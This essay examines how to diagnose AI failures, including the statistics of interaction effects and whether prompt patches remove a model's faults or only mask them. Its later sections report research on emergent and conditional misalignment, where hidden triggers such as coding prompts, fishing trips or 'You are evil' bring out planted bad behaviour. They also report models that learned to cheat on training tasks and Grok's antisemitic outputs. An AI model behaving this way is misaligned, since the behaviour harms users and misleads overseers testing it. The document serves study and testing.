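The standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect, so she needs four times as many conversations to detect an interaction of the same size. If the interaction is half as large, she needs four times as many again, or 16 times as many in total. Yates's convention of halving the interaction doesn't reduce the number she needs, because it halves both the effect and its standard error.

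Suppose failure rates are around 20%. She needs about 500 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 10 points at the usual 5% significance level, and about 8,000 to have the same chance of detecting an interaction of 5 points. At six cents per conversation, the price used earlier, the cost rises from $30 to $480.

Gringras planned for 500 cases per group to detect a drop of about 5.8 points from a safety score of 90%. By the same arithmetic, a difference between two such drops would have to be about 8 points to have the same chance of being detected.

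Large joint failures are much easier to detect. In a version of the refund case with two components, where the failure rate is 40% with both and 1% otherwise, roughly 15 conversations per configuration would be enough. If the rates were 1% and 0.1% instead, she would need about 1,250. The difficult cases are rare failures and modest interactions. A company can often ignore a modest interaction when the failure isn't serious, but it needs to detect even rare failures that lead an agent to delete a customer's records.

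### The answer depends on the scale

Even with perfect data, the number of interactions would depend on the scale used to measure them. In the lung cancer data, changing the scale changed whether the interaction was positive or negative, and it can also change whether there is one at all. Suppose the failure rate is 1% with neither component new, 4% with only the first new, 10% with only the second new and 40% with both new.

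| Second component | Rate with first old | Rate with first new | Change in points | Ratio of rates | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1% | 4% | +3 | 4 | 4.1 |
| New | 10% | 40% | +30 | 4 | 6.0 |

The interaction is large in percentage points (40 − 4 − 10 + 1 = +27). It is absent in ratios, because the first component multiplies the rate by four with or without the second. It is modest in odds, the scale that logistic regression uses.

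This isn't a peculiarity of the numbers. With the notation used earlier, no interaction in points means that *p*₁₁ = *p*₁₀ + *p*₀₁ − *p*₀₀, and no interaction in ratios means that *p*₁₁*p*₀₀ = *p*₁₀*p*₀₁. Both can be true only if

(*p*₁₀ − *p*₀₀)(*p*₀₁ − *p*₀₀) = 0

so at least one component must have no effect by itself. Whenever each of two components changes the failure rate on its own, they interact on at least one of the two scales.

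Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much greater change in the model's behaviour than a rise from 50% to 54%, though both are four points. That is a good reason to use odds when studying what influences a model, but not when deciding what a repair will achieve. In the table, restoring the first component alone removes 30 points and restoring the second alone removes 36. These add up to 66 points, although there are only 39 to explain, so single swaps overcount even though a researcher working in ratios would report no interaction.

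Probabilities may also naturally multiply in many AI failures. If an agent fails only when it retrieves a bad document and then doesn't check it, the chance of failure is the product of the two probabilities. *The Compliance Trap* proposes a similar model, in which a misleading memory does harm only after passing through several stages. In such a model, an interaction can be large in percentage points but small on another scale.

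Reversals, such as the one in Gemini 3 Flash's recall, remain reversals on all three scales, so investigators who want to avoid arguments about scale can look for them first.

### What would settle the question

A useful count would start with failures that nobody had selected for being interesting. Companies tend to publish accounts of unusual incidents, like the five described earlier. A better source would be every rollback at several companies over a year.

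For each failure, the investigators would decide on the list of components and the reference configuration before testing, then run every combination, or at least swaps in both directions, on the same new set of requests. They would publish the number of conversations and failures in each configuration so others could recalculate the interaction on any scale. They would also need to agree in advance how large an interaction must be to count, for example, large enough that single swaps would lead to the wrong repair.

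The sample wouldn't have to be large. If 30 out of 100 failures involved such an interaction, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way, which is precise enough for a company to judge whether single swaps usually suffice. The answer might differ between chatbots and agents that use many tools.

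## Whether a prompt fix removes the fault or hides it

Suppose the retailer leaves all four components in place and adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant never to promise a refund that current policy forbids. The failure rate drops from 40% to 1%. The new line is a prompt patch, an instruction that suppresses unwanted behaviour without changing the model. People can reasonably disagree about whether it has removed the fault or hidden it.

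On one view, the failure was a fault in the whole configuration, because customers always talk to a model combined with a prompt, a memory and documents. The retailer changed that combination and the failure stopped, so the patch is a real repair. It is also quick to add and easy to undo. When GPT-4o began flattering its users, OpenAI changed the system prompt the day before it started to roll back the model.

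On the other view, the model is disposed to make such promises, and the patch only suppresses that disposition. The promises will return where the patch is absent, such as in another product that uses the same model, and may return where its effect is weak, perhaps late in a long conversation.

### A fragile glass in packing material

On the simplest account of dispositions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to break when struck if, and only if, it would break if struck. A glass wrapped in packing material seems to be a counterexample, because it wouldn't break if struck but most of us would still call it fragile. The philosopher Mark Johnston called the packing a masker because it blocks the process that leads from the blow to the break and leaves the glass itself unchanged.

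Adding a line to a prompt changes none of the numbers that the model learned in training. The patch can therefore stop a customer's complaint from triggering the fault while the fault remains in the model, much as packing protects a glass from a blow without making the glass less fragile.

Two other philosophers, Choi and Gundersen, deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They think it has a different disposition, to break when struck *without its packing*. A defender of the configuration view can describe the patched assistant in the same way. One reply is that fragility depends only on the glass itself, so the packed glass must be fragile because an identical unpacked glass is. This reply is somewhat persuasive for AI models, because many companies may use the same model with different prompts, and the retailer's patch protects none of the others.

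The retailer needs to know how often the model fails with and without the patch, across the situations where it will be used. It doesn't have to settle what to call the glasses, because both sides agree about which ones would break.

Manley and Wasserman's account is closer to what the retailer needs. They hold that an object is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible cases where it is struck. Dispositions then come in degrees, and a tester can estimate one by averaging failure rates over many contexts, though it is hard to decide how much each case should count.

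The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the opposite of a masker, a mimicker, which makes an object behave as if it had a disposition it lacks. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but someone who hates styrofoam might hear the distinctive sound it makes when struck and tear it apart. Similarly, a system prompt that orders an assistant to approve every refund would lead almost any model to make forbidden promises. Bad behaviour under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a disposition, unless other models behave well under the same prompt.

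### OpenAI's goblins

From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company traced the habit.

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the word "goblin" a few times asked to include it in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming. The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked again.

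Goblin mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's optional Nerdy personality. Its system prompt instructed the model to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it ((66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5)).

Many investigators would have blamed the prompt at this point. Removing it should have cut goblin mentions by about two-thirds, if the responses to Nerdy's users had then become like everyone else's. OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped.

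But OpenAI also suspected its training. It used Codex to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score the outputs with those words higher. An unbiased signal would presumably do so in about half.

This explained the goblin mentions in Nerdy's responses but not the third that appeared elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin and gremlin mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present. Made-up numbers show why the scale matters here too. If mentions per 10,000 responses doubled from 78 to 156 with the prompt and from 1 to 2 without it, the absolute increase would be 78 with the prompt and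 only 1 without it.

OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. It describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which mention creatures, so the model mentions creatures more often. Engineers then reuse some of the model's outputs as training examples, which strengthens the habit. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training examples. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

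The evidence for this spread is good but not conclusive, because something else in training could have raised both rates together. OpenAI could check by training the same model without the Nerdy reward, but it hasn't reported doing so.

GPT-5.5 was an accidental test of the prompt explanation because it never had the Nerdy personality. It still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had by then removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex.

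They responded with a prompt patch that, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, tells the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

### Taking the patch off

OpenAI also published a command for users who want the goblins back. It copies GPT-5.5's Codex instructions, deletes every line that contains the word "goblins", and starts Codex with the rest. This ablates the patch while keeping the model, the tools and the other instructions the same, so if the goblins return, the patch was masking them. OpenAI evidently expects them to return, but it hasn't published counts of goblin mentions with and without those lines.

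Comparing GPT-5.5 with earlier models in Codex would be a worse test, because the model and the prompt changed together. Random Chaos' *OpenAI's Codex system prompt bans GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins*, a summary of an Ars Technica report, notes that the prompts for earlier models lack the prohibition. A user who saw no mention of goblins from GPT-5.5 or the earlier models could wrongly conclude that GPT-5.5 never had the habit.

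Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, provides some outside evidence of how GPT-5.5 behaves without the patch. It plotted how often successive GPT models used such words. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Arena's remark that it had no instruction against gremlins, so it got to see GPT-5.5 "run free".

The same post then describes a small experiment on five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, each tested with and without the Codex prompt. Asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" in 8 of 10 tries without the prompt and in none with it. GPT-5.5 never chose it in either condition. When the author asked what the models would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, goblins came up in only 2 of 100 answers. The author took this as evidence against training as the cause and suspected that coding personas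 sometimes lead the models to mention goblins.

This experiment is well designed because it tests each prompt with each model version, but it is too small to rule out the goblin habit in GPT-5.5. A model that mentions goblins in a quarter of its answers would still mention none in ten answers about 6% of the time. The questions were also unlike the coding work in which OpenAI's employees had noticed the habit.

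The Codex prompt also had an effect that its writers probably didn't want. When asked whether goblins are good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" ten times out of ten without the prompt and "good" ten times out of ten with it. The author added or removed the Codex prompt as a whole, so the line about goblins may not be responsible for the change.

### Training fixes that left a trigger behind

Goblins are harmless, but more serious behaviour can also survive a fix that appears to work. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave in unrelated ways, such as praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied three ways of preventing it.

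One possible fix is to dilute the bad training data. The team gave GPT-4o extra training on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, then asked it eight questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. In mixtures with up to 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. The team also tried a system prompt asking for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code training. With that prompt, 22.3% of answers were misaligned even when the mixture was only 20% insecure code. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding figures were 2.1% and 31.2%.

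Without the finetuning, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the coding prompt, so the prompt alone didn't cause them. The training data and the prompt caused the failure jointly, and their combined effect was about 22 percentage points larger than the sum of their separate effects. Cutting the insecure code from 90% of the finetuning mixture to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt only from 25.0% to 22.3%.

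The trigger can also be an everyday subject. In another experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, 8.7% of GPT-4o's answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to a user bored on a road trip.

Training on good data afterwards is another way to prevent emergent misalignment, and it worked better. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful chat, its rate of misaligned answers was close to zero on the standard questions and 0.41% with the coding prompt, or about ten answers in 2,400. Dubiński and colleagues emphasise that the rate was ten times higher with the coding prompt than without it, but a developer could just as fairly say that the repair almost worked.

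In the last method, inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that excuses the bad behaviour, such as one telling the model that it is malicious. They hope the model will behave well once they remove the instruction. But *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained this way on insecure code had still learned the bad behaviour, and that the prompt "You are evil" easily brought it out.

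Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts could do this too, including an instruction for GPT-4.1 to be as truth-seeking as possible. One of the strongest triggers was nearly identical to two of the lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts, which were instructions not to fear offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of a post. Ordinary GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code both stayed aligned under this prompt. The same prompt can therefore be harmless with one version of a model and harmful with another, though this doesn't establish what was wrong with Grok.

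A prompt that forbids a behaviour can also trigger it. The team trained GPT-4.1 on examples of a Hitler persona, with an inoculation prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Telling the finished models *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought out the persona at substantial rates, though the rates varied widely between training runs. A prompt fix that names the behaviour it forbids might occasionally do the same.

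The results were milder for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B, when the models trained on their own outputs, which is closer to how companies use reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions, either from its own examples or from another model's. With the exact inoculation prompt, 11.6% of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned after training on its own examples, compared with 21.6% after training on the other model's. Similar and opposite prompts triggered no misaligned answers when it had trained on its own examples. Including written reasoning in the training examples also reduced misalignment, from 18.4% to 3.1% in DeepSeek-V3.1.

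All three methods are training fixes, so the results support the claim about prompt patches only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, because if retraining a model can leave a tendency in place, it would be surprising if adding a sentence to its prompt removed one. But Dubiński and colleagues planted these tendencies in small finetuning runs, so their results don't show how often the ordinary faults of AI products appear only when a trigger is present.

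Dubiński and colleagues describe a more realistic example from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who studied models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks and had become misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. The retailer could make the same mistake by testing its patch only on short chats when the assistant can also issue refunds with its tools.

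MacDiarmid and colleagues had better results with inoculation prompting, which reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Their models trained on their own outputs and reasoned throughout, which may explain the difference.

### Grok 4 and its surname

On 15 July 2025, a week after Grok called itself "MechaHitler", xAI changed the system prompt of a newer model, Grok 4, partly because that model had been using the same name. The evidence points to a different fault, even though the repeated name looks like a sign that one tendency had survived the first repair.

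The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4 has no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the web, found a viral meme about the 8 July incident and answered "MechaHitler". xAI had blamed the 8 July behaviour itself on retired instructions that led Grok to go along with hostile posts. The search results could have produced what looked like the same fault, since any model that trusted them might have given that answer. xAI could check this by asking Grok 4 for its surname with web search turned off. If it still answered "MechaHitler", the name would have to come from the model itself or its prompt.

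Grok 4's habit of consulting Elon Musk's opinions is more likely to be a disposition. When a user asked which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched for Musk's posts. The Decoder reports that nothing in the system prompt told it to do this, and that it didn't look up Musk's opinion on the best type of mango. When asked who *one* should support, instead of who it supported, Grok gave a more detailed answer with a range of sources.

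xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, but knew that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. The prompt patch told Grok 4 to rely on its own independent analysis. Two days earlier, a comment in the prompt had promised a fix to the underlying model, so xAI itself seems to have regarded the prompt as a stopgap.

To correct Grok 4's answers about its surname, xAI told it not to trust outside sources about its identity and to avoid searching in such cases. It later added "even when asked", perhaps because users had found a way around the first version. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that the company also seems to have removed lines that allowed political incorrectness and called for a "fantastic" dry sense of humour. Because xAI made several edits together and published no failure rates,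 outsiders can't tell which edit helped or whether Grok 4 would still consult Musk without the patch.

A prompt fix can also fail to carry over to the next model. According to The Decoder, xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts, but Grok 4's prompt still contained such a permission.

### Prompts tested across contexts and models

Few published experiments vary a patch, the model and the context together. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest for prompts that a company actually uses. It introduces SURF, a tool that automatically searches for ordinary requests that provoke a particular kind of bad answer. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 5+8=13.

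This fault depended on phrasing. Haiku rejected "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 tries but never rejected "Is it true that 2+5=7?" in another 20. A developer who tested a patch only with the second question would think it had worked, even if it did nothing.

The team then repeated the search with Claude's published system prompts. Failures became much rarer and harder to reproduce, but they didn't disappear. Anthropic hadn't written these prompts to fix the particular faults SURF found, so the second search tested general instructions rather than a targeted patch.

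Some of the improvement may come from the prompts adding text, regardless of what they say. In Tülu 3, an open model that wrongly rejected true statements about inventions, putting almost any earlier exchange before the question lowered the failure rate, even when the exchange was an example of the fault. To check whether a patch appears to work only for this reason, a tester should compare it with a neutral line of about the same length.

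*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) compared models with and without special finetuning. It used system prompts to ask for one behaviour and counted how often a different one, which the prompts never mentioned, appeared. In the finetuned models, it appeared in 45% to 56% of responses, depending on the pair of behaviours. The same prompts never produced it in the other models, so the prompts alone were not the cause, and the finetuned models did have a disposition of their own. A prompt fix that asks for one behaviour could bring out another in the same way.

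A prompt fix can also remain in place after the model no longer has the fault it was meant to suppress. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that the new model writes more concisely by default, so OpenAI suggests that developers revisit instructions to be concise. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a worse case, in which instructions to check work that were written for earlier models make Claude Opus 5 check too much. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that cutting Claude Code's system prompt by 80% caused no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations.

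*Delete your CLAUDE.md every six months* (Vonk, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team deletes the whole system prompt when a new model arrives, uses the product for real work, and restores a line only when the model repeatedly makes the same mistake. This is a sensible way to find out which instructions about coding style still matter, but a bad way to test a patch against a rare and serious failure, such as an agent deleting customers' records, because the patch would be restored only after the failure had happened repeatedly.

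### How to test for a masking patch

Deleting the patch from the failing configuration can't decide between the two views, because both predict that the failure will return. The tester needs to know whether the model also fails without the original trigger, and whether the patch works in situations its author didn't think of. The following procedure tests both:

1. Ask someone who hasn't seen the patch to collect the test contexts. These should include the original failure, the same situation without the suspected trigger, and some unusual cases, such as long conversations, other languages, requests in the form of code and tasks that arrive from another agent.
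2. Test each context with the patch, without it, and with a neutral line of similar length.
3. Do all this on at least two model versions.
4. Count any new faults the patch causes, such as refusing refunds that the policy allows.
5. Repeat the tests after every model update, and add any contexts in which customers have since found failures.

Testing with the protection off has a precedent. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.5 Instant* explains that the company runs its evaluations on the base model without system-level safeguards.

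Three prompts, two models and six contexts make 36 combinations. At 300 conversations each and six cents per conversation, the test costs $648. If a combination produces no failures in 300 conversations, the tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 1%.

The table gives made-up results for one model and three of the contexts.

| Context | Share of conversations | Failures without the patch | Failures with the patch |
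|---|---|---|---|
| Short question about a refund | 90% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Long conversation | 9% | 12% | 6% |
| Request in the form of code | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| Weighted average | 100% | 10.3% | 1.2% |

The patch removes 88% of the failures overall but none of those in requests that look like code. The bottom row is an estimate of the disposition in Manley and Wasserman's sense, with each context weighted by how often it occurs. The retailer shouldn't rely on this estimate alone, because a customer who discovers that code-like requests still cause the failure could use one every time.

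Some results would favour one view over the other.

| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Without the patch, the model fails only when the original trigger is present | Configuration view |
| Without the patch, the model also fails in many contexts that lack the trigger | Disposition view |
| With the patch, failures stay rare even in contexts its author didn't foresee | Configuration view |
| With the patch, failures return in some of those contexts | Disposition view |
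| The neutral line works as well as the patch | Neither, but the patch's wording isn't what helps |
| A new model doesn't fail even without the patch | Neither, but the patch may no longer be needed |

The goblins kept appearing without the Nerdy prompt, which favours the disposition view. The original refund case favours the configuration view, because the model makes forbidden promises only when three other components are in place.

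A test like this can more easily show that a patch is hiding a tendency than that no tendency remains. Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know what was in the misaligned training data is unlikely to guess a trigger such as a fishing trip, and there are too many possible triggers to try them all.

The retailer may not need to rule out every trigger. If it controls the prompt and the patch works in the contexts its customers use, it can reasonably keep the patch and go on testing. The model's supplier can't rely on the patch to protect its other customers, who write their own prompts and may never have heard of it.
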